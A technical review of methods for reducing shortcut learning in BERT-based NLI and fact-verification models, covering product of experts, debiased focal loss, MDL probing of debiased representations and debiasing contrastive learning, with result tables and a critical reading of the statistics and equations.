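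*Learning from others' mistakes* found the same problem in question answering, where the model picks out an answer from a passage. Product of experts lowered the standard score from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised the score on passages with distracting sentences only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding ordinary cross-entropy back improved both scores, to 86.5 and 56.8. The researchers suggest that their small bias-only model had learned useful information as well as shortcuts. When they used a bias-only model of 41 million parameters for MNLI, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI itself, worse than guessing. When the bias-only model is too capable, the main model learns little except to contradict its predictions.

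Reweighting examples lowers a pretrained model's accuracy only modestly on a large dataset, as long as the bias-only model is narrow. Debiased focal loss reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.5% to 89.6%, while InferSent, an older sentence encoder without BERT's pretraining, fell from 84.2% to 73.5%. BERT seems to need fewer of the easy examples because it has already learned more about language in pretraining.

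Clark and colleagues acknowledge the objection. They write that an ideal method would block the shortcut but still require the model to solve the easy examples by other means, and they suspect that this would take "a more clear-box method" that regulates how the model reaches its answers. None of the losses described above directly limits what the representation contains. A model can also switch to a shortcut that its bias-only model misses, and Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiasing can make the targeted shortcut easier to detect with a probe.

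## What probes find inside debiased models

Mendelson and Belinkov trained probes on the representations of debiased BERT models to test whether example-level methods that raise scores on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric also lead models to learn more robust features. In most cases, the probes detected the targeted shortcut more easily than in a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The finding motivated much of the later work on feature-level debiasing because it suggests that a method can weaken a shortcut's influence on the predictions while making the shortcut more prominent in the representation.

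### Three probing tasks

Each probing task asks whether a sentence pair has a property that a short program can check from the text. For a premise $p$ and a hypothesis $h$, Mendelson and Belinkov define three:

- Negation words: $h$ contains at least one of 27 listed words, among them "no", "nobody", "never", "empty" and contractions ending in "n't". In FEVER, the claim takes the place of $h$.
- Overlap: every word of $h$ occurs in $p$, in any order.
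- Subsequence: $h$ is a subsequence of $p$.

The HANS pair "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" counts as overlap but not as a subsequence, because the sentences share the same words in a different order. The negation task is crude, since it ignores double negatives and any negation in the premise. The constituent rule has no task because too few MNLI pairs fit it.

Most pairs in the original datasets have none of these properties, so a probe could score well by always answering "no". To prevent this, the researchers keep every pair with the property and sample an equal number without it. The balanced training sets range from 4,438 examples for subsequences in SNLI to 126,232 for negation words in MNLI. The MNLI overlap set has 18,542 examples, of which 9,271 are overlapping pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419, so the matching here was evidently looser.

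The researchers then remove the classification head from each trained model, freeze the rest, and feed only the vector for the special start marker to a linear probe. They train every model with five random seeds and report averages.

### From probe accuracy to compression

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed for part-of-speech tagging that high probe accuracy can come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model slightly older than BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a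 selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Compression takes account of how difficult it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. The measure comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which treats probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both use a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1.

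Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the code must also account for the cost of the probe. Online coding does this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. With the MNLI overlap set and the block sizes that Mendelson and Belinkov use, it works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 2% of the labels, about 371, at one bit each.
2. Both train an identical probe on those 371 examples, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next 185 labels.
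3. Both retrain on all 556 examples received so far, and Alice encodes the next block.
4. They repeat this with growing blocks. For the last one, a probe trained on 67.6% of the data encodes the remaining 6,008 labels.

With $K$ possible labels, $n$ examples and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total cost and the compression are:

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big), \qquad C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

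Here $z$ stands for the representations and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If a property is easy to read from the representations, the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and most labels take few bits to encode. If the probe needs thousands of examples to reach the same final accuracy, the labels in the early blocks take more bits and compression is lower.

A uniform code for the MNLI overlap set needs 18,542 bits, one per label. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a compression of 3.2, or about 5,800 bits. The debiased model with the most extractable bias has a compression of 4.9, or about 3,800 bits.

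Voita and Titov found that codelength can distinguish real tasks from control tasks when accuracy cannot. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, their probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

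The absolute bit counts for the debiased models are less certain than the comparison between them. On a model with random weights, the overlap probe is right only 59.7% of the time. A probe that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.6, and is right about that often, needs roughly 0.97 bits per label, a compression of about 1.03. But Mendelson and Belinkov report 1.4 for this probe, and similar values for several others that are near chance. These values are close to $1/\ln 2$, or 1.44, the factor that would appear if the uniform code were measured in bits and the online code in natural-logarithm units. In that case, the correct counts for the two models would be about 8,400 and 5,500 bits, and the ratio between them would be unchanged.

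### The extractability ladder

The table gives the results on MNLI. "End to end" means the bias-only model trains alongside the main model. The HANS columns show accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for the matching rule.

| Training | Bias-only model | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | HANS overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
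| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Debiased focal loss, end to end | overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Product of experts, end to end | overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT, small sample | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | BERT, small sample | 4.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
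| Debiased focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Debiased focal loss, end to end | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product of experts, end to end | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

Extractability rises at each stage of training. The overlap probe's accuracy rises from 59.7% to 77.4% with pretraining and to 88.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and it reaches about 91% to 94% in the debiased models. Fine-tuning on MNLI therefore adds more than debiasing does, but every debiased model scores above the ordinary one. Compression is a better measure than accuracy for comparing the debiased models with the ordinary one, because the probes' test sets are small. The test set for subsequences in MNLI has 154 examples, so one example changes accuracy by 0.65 points.

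Debiasing also raises compression for negation words, by an amount that depends on the dataset. On SNLI, compression rises from 3.48 with ordinary fine-tuning to between 4.41 and 5.24 with debiasing. On MNLI, it rises from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85. On FEVER, it rises only slightly, from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and for some models the change is smaller than the variation between seeds.

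Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of debiasing within one method, training MNLI models using debiased focal loss with the exponent $\gamma$ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Overlap and subsequence became more extractable as $\gamma$ increased. This is better causal evidence than a comparison between methods, because only the strength of the debiasing changes.

To test whether debiased models retain more information of every kind, the researchers ran nine tasks from SentEval, a set of probing tasks for linguistic properties such as verb tense and parse tree depth. On average, the debiased models had slightly higher compression than the fine-tuned baseline on all nine, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For the number of the subject (singular or plural), compression rose from 1.83 to 1.96, or 7%. For overlap, it was about a third higher in the average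 debiased model than in the baseline. A general gain in linguistic information may therefore explain a little of the increase, but not most of it.

### How well the numbers support the claim

In the abstract, Mendelson and Belinkov make a stronger claim, that the harder one pushes a model to be unbiased, the more bias its representations encode. To support this, they correlate the debiased models' gains in robustness with their compression. With so few models, only a large correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance. The last column gives the correlation needed for a two-sided $p$ of 0.05.

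| Shortcut | Training data | Debiased models | Correlation | Needed for $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| Negation words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

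None of the seven reaches the threshold, though overlap on SNLI misses it by only 0.002. Six are positive, which is suggestive, but the tests are not independent because the overlap and subsequence rows use the same models and every subsequence pair is also an overlap pair.

Among the MNLI models, compression for overlap is only loosely related to gains on HANS. Confidence regularisation has one of the highest compressions, 4.6, but the smallest gain on HANS. Product of experts with a frozen TinyBERT has the lowest compression of the debiased models, 3.6, but scores ten points higher than confidence regularisation on the same HANS pairs.

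The evidence is much stronger for the simpler claim that debiasing makes shortcuts more extractable than ordinary fine-tuning does. Across the seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, 46 of the 50 comparisons support it. All four exceptions are on SNLI, where confidence regularisation and one version of debiased focal loss with TinyBERT lower the compression for both overlap and subsequence. With confidence regularisation, overlap compression falls from 4.6 to 4.2 while accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rises from 48.4% to 62.0%. Robustness can therefore improve without the shortcut becoming more extractable. The reverse happens on MNLI, where debiased focal loss trained end to end with TinyBERT raises compression for negation words but lowers accuracy on the hard subset from 76.7% to 75.6%.

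### What else the probe might be reading

A balanced probing set has equal numbers of overlapping and other pairs, but the two groups can still differ in other ways, such as their labels. If 89% of the overlapping pairs are entailments, as in the count by McCoy and colleagues, and about a third of the other pairs are entailments, a probe could reach roughly 78% accuracy by predicting "overlap" whenever the vector indicates entailment. After a reviewer raised this problem, Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the probing with examples from one label at a time and reported the same trends.

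Length is harder to rule out. The researchers did not match the two groups for length, and a short hypothesis is more likely than a long one to have all its words in the premise. SentEval includes a sentence-length task, but the ordinary fine-tuned model's compression on it varied so much between seeds (1.49, with a standard deviation of 1.2) that the comparison is of little use.

Control tasks can test for such alternatives if they match what the probe could exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states would lead to a correct answer when transplanted.

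The probes' success depended partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. A comparable control for overlap would shuffle the labels among pairs of similar length.

Memorisation, the original reason for control tasks, is probably a smaller worry here. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that a probe with a single linear layer cannot succeed by memorising if it is tested on new items. The overlap probes largely meet both conditions. Researchers also disagree about whether memorisation should count against a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that learning a language includes memorising its words, and prefers a more accurate probe even if its selectivity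 is low. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

The word "encoded" also needs a caveat, because compression measures how easily a linear probe can read a property, not how much information the vector holds. Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing about its input. Debiasing could therefore rearrange existing information so that a linear probe finds it sooner. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* argues that probing should measure something similar, namely how far a representation predisposes a learner towards a task.

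### Why debiasing might raise extractability

Mendelson and Belinkov do not test a mechanism, but the loss functions suggest some. On the MNLI overlap pairs, debiased focal loss already overcorrects at $\gamma = 2$, where non-entailed pairs carry 89% of the total weight. At $\gamma = 4$ they carry 99.8%. The model therefore lowers its loss by detecting overlap and treating it as a sign of non-entailment. This fits the experiment that varied $\gamma$. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the model with the highest overlap compression used $\gamma = 1$, where by this calculation there is no correlation to exploit.

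Product of experts can create a similar incentive. If training fits the combined prediction perfectly, the main model's log-probabilities must satisfy:

$$\log p_m(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_b(y \mid x^b) + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every label. The subtracted term depends on the shortcut, and it cancels only if the bias-only model is accurate and the method's independence assumption holds. If 89% of overlapping pairs are entailments but the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 99%, then the main model, with no other evidence, must give entailment a probability of only about 8% to compensate. It can do this only if it detects the overlap. Such overconfidence is plausible because Mendelson and Belinkov weight the loss of their overlap-based model to encourage biased predictions.

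A more benign possibility is that a correct solution also needs the shortcut feature. To determine that "The lawyer called the judge" does not follow from "The judge called the lawyer", a model has to match the words and then compare their roles. A representation that encodes the matches will also encode the overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov similarly write that greater extractability of negation is "not necessarily a bad trait". Their probe detects only whether a negation word is present, while the model may have learned finer distinctions about what the negation means, which could help it generalise.

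These explanations have different implications for robustness, and finding an encoded feature with a probe does not show whether the classification head uses it. The HANS scores in this experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations because they cover only non-entailed pairs, on which a model would do well whether it had reversed the overlap rule or learned the syntax.

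## Debiasing contrastive learning, step by step

Example-level methods improve scores on challenge sets but usually make the targeted shortcut easier to read from the representation. Debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), a training method that Lyu and colleagues published at the 2023 AAAI conference, works on the representation directly. During fine-tuning, DCT pulls together the vectors of examples that share a label but not a shortcut, and pushes apart the vectors of examples that share a shortcut but not a label.

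Training BERT on MNLI with DCT raised HANS accuracy by seven points without lowering MNLI accuracy. The shortcuts were harder to detect with probes than after ordinary fine-tuning, but still easy to detect. The experiments do not establish that the change in the representation caused the higher HANS accuracy.

### How contrastive learning works

Cross-entropy loss compares a prediction with a label, while a contrastive loss compares vectors with one another. For each example, called the anchor, it needs at least one positive, whose vector should be similar to the anchor's, and some negatives, whose vectors should differ from it. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, worked with unlabelled photographs. They took two random crops of the same photograph as anchor and positive, and crops of other photographs as negatives. If the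 anchor has vector $q$, the positive $k_+$ and the negatives $k_1, \dots, k_K$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp(q \cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

The dot product $q \cdot k$ measures similarity and, for vectors of length 1, runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would give the positive when choosing between it and the negatives, so the loss is low when the positive is closer to the anchor than any negative is.

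In a labelled dataset, any example with the anchor's label can serve as a positive. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) uses these positives to train an encoder to give all examples of a class similar vectors. It also shows that most of the gradient comes from hard cases, meaning positives that are still far from the anchor and negatives that are close to it. The choice of hard cases therefore strongly influences what the encoder learns.

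In *KNN-BERT*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) applied supervised contrastive learning with a momentum queue to fine-tuning BERT. For each anchor, they picked the most and least similar examples with the same label as positives. They wanted models to withstand attacks that replace words to change the prediction, and did not consider dataset shortcuts. DCT uses nearly the same loss but adds a bias-only model to choose the examples.

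### Choosing what to pull together and push apart

Suppose the training set pairs the premise "The manager praised the assistant after the meeting" with the hypothesis "The assistant praised the manager." The label is neutral, since the assistant may or may not have returned the praise. But every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that relies on the overlap shortcut would tend to predict entailment.

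Lyu and colleagues first fine-tune TinyBERT, their bias-only model, on the whole training set and save a copy after each epoch (one pass through the data). TinyBERT might give the invented pair probabilities of 0.82 for entailment, 0.13 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction.

Next comes a filter for confident errors. Let $c$ be the label that TinyBERT considers most likely for example $x_i$, and $b_{i,c}$ the probability it gives that label. The filtered set, which Lyu and colleagues call the debiasing dataset, is:

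$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{debias}} = \{(x_i, y_i) \mid b_{i,c} \geq \lambda \text{ and } c \neq y_i\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.6$$

The invented pair passes the filter because 0.82 exceeds the threshold and entailment is the wrong answer. The filter is meant to find examples with a shortcut that points to the wrong label. It probably does in most cases, since the confident errors that *Learning from others' mistakes* examined mostly involved negation or word overlap. In one of the negation errors, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." The 14% of these errors with neither cue could reflect other shortcuts or annotator mistakes.

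For each anchor, DCT then takes as positives the 150 examples in the filtered set that have the same label and are farthest from it by Euclidean distance. For the invented pair, these are neutral pairs that TinyBERT got wrong. One might have the premise "The shop closes at six on weekdays" and the hypothesis "The shop does not open on Sundays", which TinyBERT would probably label a contradiction because of the word "not". This pair's cue is negation rather than the word overlap in the invented pair, so neither shortcut helps the encoder give the two pairs similar vectors. The encoder has to use something else they share, ideally that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis.

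The paper does not specify whether the distance is computed from TinyBERT's vectors or the main model's. If it uses TinyBERT's, the chosen positives would be those whose shortcuts differ most from the anchor's. If it uses the main model's, they would be the examples that are currently hardest for that model to group with the anchor, for whatever reason.

Lyu and colleagues also add the filtered examples to the training set so that there are enough positive pairs. If they add one copy of each, the invented pair counts twice in every epoch, in the cross-entropy loss as well as the contrastive loss.

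The last choice is a hard negative. DCT looks for the example with a different label that is closest to the anchor in TinyBERT's representation:

$$\mathcal{S}^{dn}_{i,k} = \Big\{\arg\min_{x_j:\; y_j \neq y_i} \big\lVert \Phi_b^k(x_i) - \Phi_b^k(x_j) \big\rVert_2 \Big\}$$

Here $\Phi_b^k$ is TinyBERT's encoder saved for epoch $k$. The nearest neighbour of the invented pair might have the premise "The editor thanked the reporter before lunch" and the hypothesis "The editor thanked the reporter", with the label entailment. Both pairs have complete overlap, so the main encoder cannot use overlap to separate them, but it can use who did what to whom.

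DCT chooses this neighbour again at every epoch. Lyu and colleagues probed BERT during ordinary fine-tuning and found that the extractability of overlap, subsequence and negation words changed from epoch to epoch. They reasoned that the most influential shortcut changes too. But the choice of neighbour depends on TinyBERT's progress in training, so repeating it helps only if the main model picks up shortcuts in a similar order.

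The entailed pair about the editor is also an anchor. Its positives are entailed pairs that TinyBERT got wrong, such as the one about Jon, and its nearest neighbour with a different label might be the pair about the manager.

### The momentum queue and the combined loss

A contrastive loss works better with thousands of negatives, far more than fit in one training batch. He, Fan and colleagues solved this with a queue that stores the vectors of recent batches and discards the oldest. Stored vectors become outdated as the encoder learns, so they computed them with a second encoder, called the momentum encoder. Its parameters are a moving average of the main encoder's and change slowly, which keeps vectors from different batches comparable.

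DCT adopts both the queue and the momentum encoder. If $z$ is a vector from the main encoder and $z'$ one from the momentum encoder, the printed loss for anchor $x_i$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|S_i^p|}\sum_{x_j \in S_i^p} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z'_j/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k \in S_i^n \setminus \{x_j\}} \exp(z_i \cdot z'_k/\tau)}$$

The set $S_i^p$ contains the 150 positives. The set $S_i^n$ contains the hard negative and the other examples in the queue whose labels differ from the anchor's.

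One hard negative can matter among thousands because the temperature is only 0.04. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, the pair about the editor has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, and 20,000 other negatives each have a similarity of 0.3. The pair about the editor then accounts for 99% of the sum in the denominator. At a temperature of 0.07, the value used in both momentum contrast and KNN-BERT, it would account for 21%. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so at 0.04 nearly all of the push is on the one example with the same shortcut. Once the main encoder has separated the two pairs, that example's share shrinks and the other negatives receive more of the push.

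The full training loss combines the contrastive loss with ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCT}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Cross-entropy trains both the encoder and the classification head, while the contrastive loss trains only the encoder. The contrastive loss has somewhat more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests, because dividing the similarities by 0.04 multiplies their gradients by 25. TinyBERT, the queue and the momentum encoder are used only during training, so the finished classifier is the same size as an ordinary BERT.

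### Two oddities in the printed equations

The denominator of the DCT loss contains only negatives, whereas that of the standard contrastive loss also includes the positive. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (2021) recommends leaving out the positive because including it weakens the gradient from an informative positive when the negatives are easy, and the gradient from informative negatives when the positive is easy. These weaker gradients slow learning with small batches.

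For a single positive, the two forms have a simple relation, which *Σ-LeWM* (2026), a paper on robot control, writes as:

$$\ell_{\text{standard}} = \log\big(1 + \exp(\ell_{\text{negatives only}})\big)$$

Both losses therefore fall together, but they differ once an example is easy. If the anchor's similarity to the positive is 0.5 and to a single negative 0.8, both losses are about 7.5. If training reverses the two similarities, the standard loss and its gradient are both close to zero, while the printed loss is −7.5 and its gradient is as large as before. With 150 positives, the standard loss concentrates on those still far from the anchor, while the printed loss pulls on all of them equally.

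Lyu and colleagues do not explain why they use the variant, and their notation suggests a slip. The denominator removes $x_j$ from the set of negatives, but $x_j$ is a positive and was never in that set. KNN-BERT, which they cite, adds the positive to the negatives at the same place in its formula.

The other oddity is in the update of the momentum encoder. Write $\theta$ for the main encoder's parameters and $\theta'$ for the momentum encoder's:

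$$\text{Standard: } \theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta' + (1-m)\,\theta \qquad\qquad \text{DCT as printed: } \theta' \leftarrow m\,\theta + (1-m)\,\theta'$$

Both papers set $m$ to 0.999. Under the standard rule, the momentum encoder moves 0.1% of the way towards the main encoder at each step, so an old value takes about 690 steps to lose half its weight. Under the printed rule, which is equivalent to the standard rule with $m = 0.001$, it moves 99.9% of the way and is almost an exact copy of the main encoder. When He, Fan and colleagues trained on photographs with different values of $m$, accuracy was 59.0% at 0.999 and 55.2% at 0.9, and at zero the training loss oscillated without converging.

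A literal implementation might do less harm in DCT, which starts from a pretrained BERT and gives cross-entropy most of the weight. But the printed version is probably a misprint, because Lyu and colleagues say that $m$ keeps the vectors in the queue consistent, which describes the standard rule. Their released code includes training scripts, processed data and trained checkpoints for all three datasets, so other researchers can check which versions of the two equations they ran. The accompanying instructions do not discuss either equation.

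### Accuracy on the original and challenge data

Lyu and colleagues compared DCT with ordinary fine-tuning and three example-level methods, and used the same TinyBERT as the bias-only model for all of them. The table gives accuracy with the reported spread.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.16 ± 0.23 | 61.22 ± 1.17 | 90.61 ± 0.15 | 72.74 ± 6.87 | 87.06 ± 0.57 | 56.53 ± 0.78 | 63.84 ± 0.83 |
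| Reweighting | 82.56 ± 0.31 | 66.18 ± 1.04 | 86.44 ± 0.24 | 80.30 ± 6.99 | 83.45 ± 0.36 | 61.56 ± 1.19 | 67.33 ± 1.04 |
| Product of experts | 81.62 ± 0.18 | 67.27 ± 1.21 | 83.69 ± 0.33 | 79.51 ± 6.42 | 82.23 ± 0.52 | 62.19 ± 1.65 | 67.36 ± 1.54 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.15 ± 0.21 | 64.89 ± 1.08 | 90.56 ± 0.11 | 83.21 ± 4.26 | 85.31 ± 0.29 | 59.69 ± 1.35 | 64.75 ± 1.28 |
| DCT | 84.19 ± 0.17 | 68.30 ± 0.85 | 90.64 ± 0.33 | 86.40 ± 4.64 | 87.12 ± 0.34 | 63.27 ± 1.62 | 68.45 ± 1.09 |

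DCT's strongest result is that it raised out-of-distribution accuracy without lowering in-distribution accuracy. Product of experts lost 2.5 points in distribution on MNLI, 6.9 on SNLI and 4.8 on FEVER, while DCT lost none. These differences are many times larger than the spreads, as are DCT's gains over ordinary fine-tuning on HANS and both versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Its 13.7-point gain on the Scramble Test is about twice the larger spread.

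DCT's lead over the best rival on each challenge set is much less certain. The lead is 1.0 point on HANS, 1.1 on each version of FEVER-Symmetric and 3.2 on the Scramble Test, and each is smaller than the spread of DCT's scores, the rival's, or both. Lyu and colleagues do not say how many runs the spreads come from. If they are standard deviations over five runs, the lead on HANS is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. However, DCT comes first on all four challenge sets.

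The choice of baselines also affects how large DCT's advantage looks. Product of experts loses less MNLI accuracy when it uses hand-chosen overlap features instead of TinyBERT, or when it mixes in some ordinary cross-entropy. The mixture in *Learning from others' mistakes* scored 1.2 points below ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and 5.5 points above it on HANS. DCT still did better on both datasets relative to its own baseline, but by less than the table suggests. On FEVER-Symmetric, the mixture gained 2.7 points, compared with 6.7 for DCT on version 1.

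Lyu and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. DCT must get at least 36.6% of the difficult, non-entailed half right, because that would be its score there if it got every entailed pair right. If it got 90% of the entailed half right, its score on the non-entailed half would be 46.6%.

### What the probes found

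Lyu and colleagues repeated Mendelson and Belinkov's probing experiments to test whether DCT changed the representation. In each cell, the first figure is compression (higher means the bias is easier to extract) and the second is probe accuracy.

| Shortcut | Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Product of experts | DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 3.29 / 88.84% | 3.68 / 92.41% | 2.79 / 85.35% |
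| Subsequence | MNLI | 3.21 / 90.91% | 3.82 / 94.10% | 2.76 / 88.96% |
| Negation words | MNLI | 2.44 / 85.35% | 2.47 / 86.70% | 1.88 / 80.31% |
| Overlap | SNLI | 4.39 / 93.82% | 4.78 / 93.22% | 3.14 / 90.63% |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 5.10 / 94.96% | 5.14 / 94.34% | 3.44 / 91.86% |
| Negation words | SNLI | 4.08 / 93.26% | 4.28 / 94.12% | 2.25 / 85.17% |
| Negation words | FEVER | 2.57 / 81.82% | 2.77 / 84.60% | 2.21 / 78.27% |

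DCT has the lowest compression and the lowest probe accuracy in all seven rows. All three example-level methods raise compression in every row, which agrees with most of what Mendelson and Belinkov found. Lyu and colleagues say the probe accuracies show the same pattern, but on SNLI several of these methods have slightly lower probe accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning.

DCT makes the shortcuts harder to extract but leaves much of the information in place. After a model is trained with DCT on MNLI, a linear probe still detects complete word overlap with 85.35% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the accuracy from pretrained BERT's 77.4% to 88.8%, so DCT undoes about 30% of what fine-tuning adds. The compression scores give a similar estimate, about 36%. The same table also lists 85.35% for negation words under ordinary fine-tuning, which may be a coincidence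 or a copying error, but the compression scores do not depend on that figure.

The evidence for subsequence on MNLI is weaker on accuracy alone. The drop of 1.95 points is three of the 154 test examples, which is smaller than the spread between baseline runs. The drop in compression, from 3.21 ± 0.24 to 2.76 ± 0.13, is clearer.

It is also unclear whether DCT removes shortcuts specifically. A supervised contrastive loss gives examples with the same label similar vectors, which can remove any detail that distinguishes them, useful or not. Li and colleagues selected only some of the possible positives partly because they feared that using all of them would damage semantic information. Mendelson and Belinkov had checked nine linguistic properties alongside the shortcuts, but Lyu and colleagues probed only the shortcuts. If tense or sentence length also became harder to extract under DCT, the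 lower figures for overlap would be less impressive.

Lyu and colleagues also plotted the vectors of 200 HANS examples in two dimensions. Entailed and non-entailed pairs were mixed together after ordinary fine-tuning and easier to tell apart with DCT. Because all 200 examples had high word overlap, the plot suggests that the encoder trained with DCT learned something that separates the labels, but it cannot show whether the encoder still represents overlap.

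### What the ablations can separate

To see which parts of DCT matter, Lyu and colleagues removed its two sampling strategies, separately and together, on MNLI. In each case, they used random examples with the appropriate labels instead.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.16 | 61.22 |
| Contrastive loss, random positives and negatives | 84.57 | 63.24 |
| With the hard negative only | 83.94 | 65.88 |
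| With the filtered set and distant positives only | 83.54 | 65.79 |
| Full DCT | 84.19 | 68.30 |

The contrastive loss alone accounts for 2 of the 7 points gained on HANS. Each strategy adds about 2.5 points by itself, and together they add 5.1, so they appear to help in different ways. However, these figures have no reported spreads, and differences of this size are only about two or three times the spread of the main HANS result.

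The version without distant positives also lacks the filtered set, so its encoder no longer pulls together examples with different shortcuts, and its training data no longer contains extra copies of the confident errors. Those copies are a crude form of example-level debiasing. If the filter caught all 261 MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule and added one copy of each, entailments would fall from 89% to 81% of the overlapping pairs, even without a contrastive loss. The comparison lacks a control model that trains on the extra copies but draws its positives at random.

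Oversampling is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the version with only the hard negative uses no extra copies and still beats the plain contrastive loss by 2.6 points. This is the paper's best evidence for a feature-level effect. Probe results for each ablated version would strengthen it, since they might show whether the changes that raise the HANS score also make overlap harder to extract.

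The ablations also do not test whether choosing the hard negative again at each epoch helps. They compare the nearest neighbour with random negatives, but not with a neighbour chosen once and kept throughout training.

HANS accuracy is sensitive to some settings. Each row in the table below varies one setting and keeps the others at their chosen values.

| Setting | HANS accuracy at each value |
|---|---|
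| Filter threshold | 0.4: 66.27; 0.5: 67.13; 0.6: 68.30; 0.7: 66.81; 0.8: 64.91 |
| Number of positives | 75: 66.94; 100: 67.15; 150: 68.30; 500: 66.14; 1,000: 66.82 |
| Number of hard negatives | 0: 65.79; 1: 68.30; 5: 68.25; 10: 68.06; 20: 68.15 |

DCT beats product of experts, which scored 67.27%, at only one of the five thresholds and one of the five numbers of positives, but at any number of hard negatives from 1 to 20. Lyu and colleagues explain the threshold results by saying that a low value admits errors unrelated to shortcuts, while a high value leaves too few examples, and too little variety among them. That is plausible, but chance could produce a similar peak. If all five thresholds were equally good and each score varied by 0.85 points, as in the main result, the best of the five would exceed their average by about one point by chance, which is as large as DCT's lead over product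 of experts.

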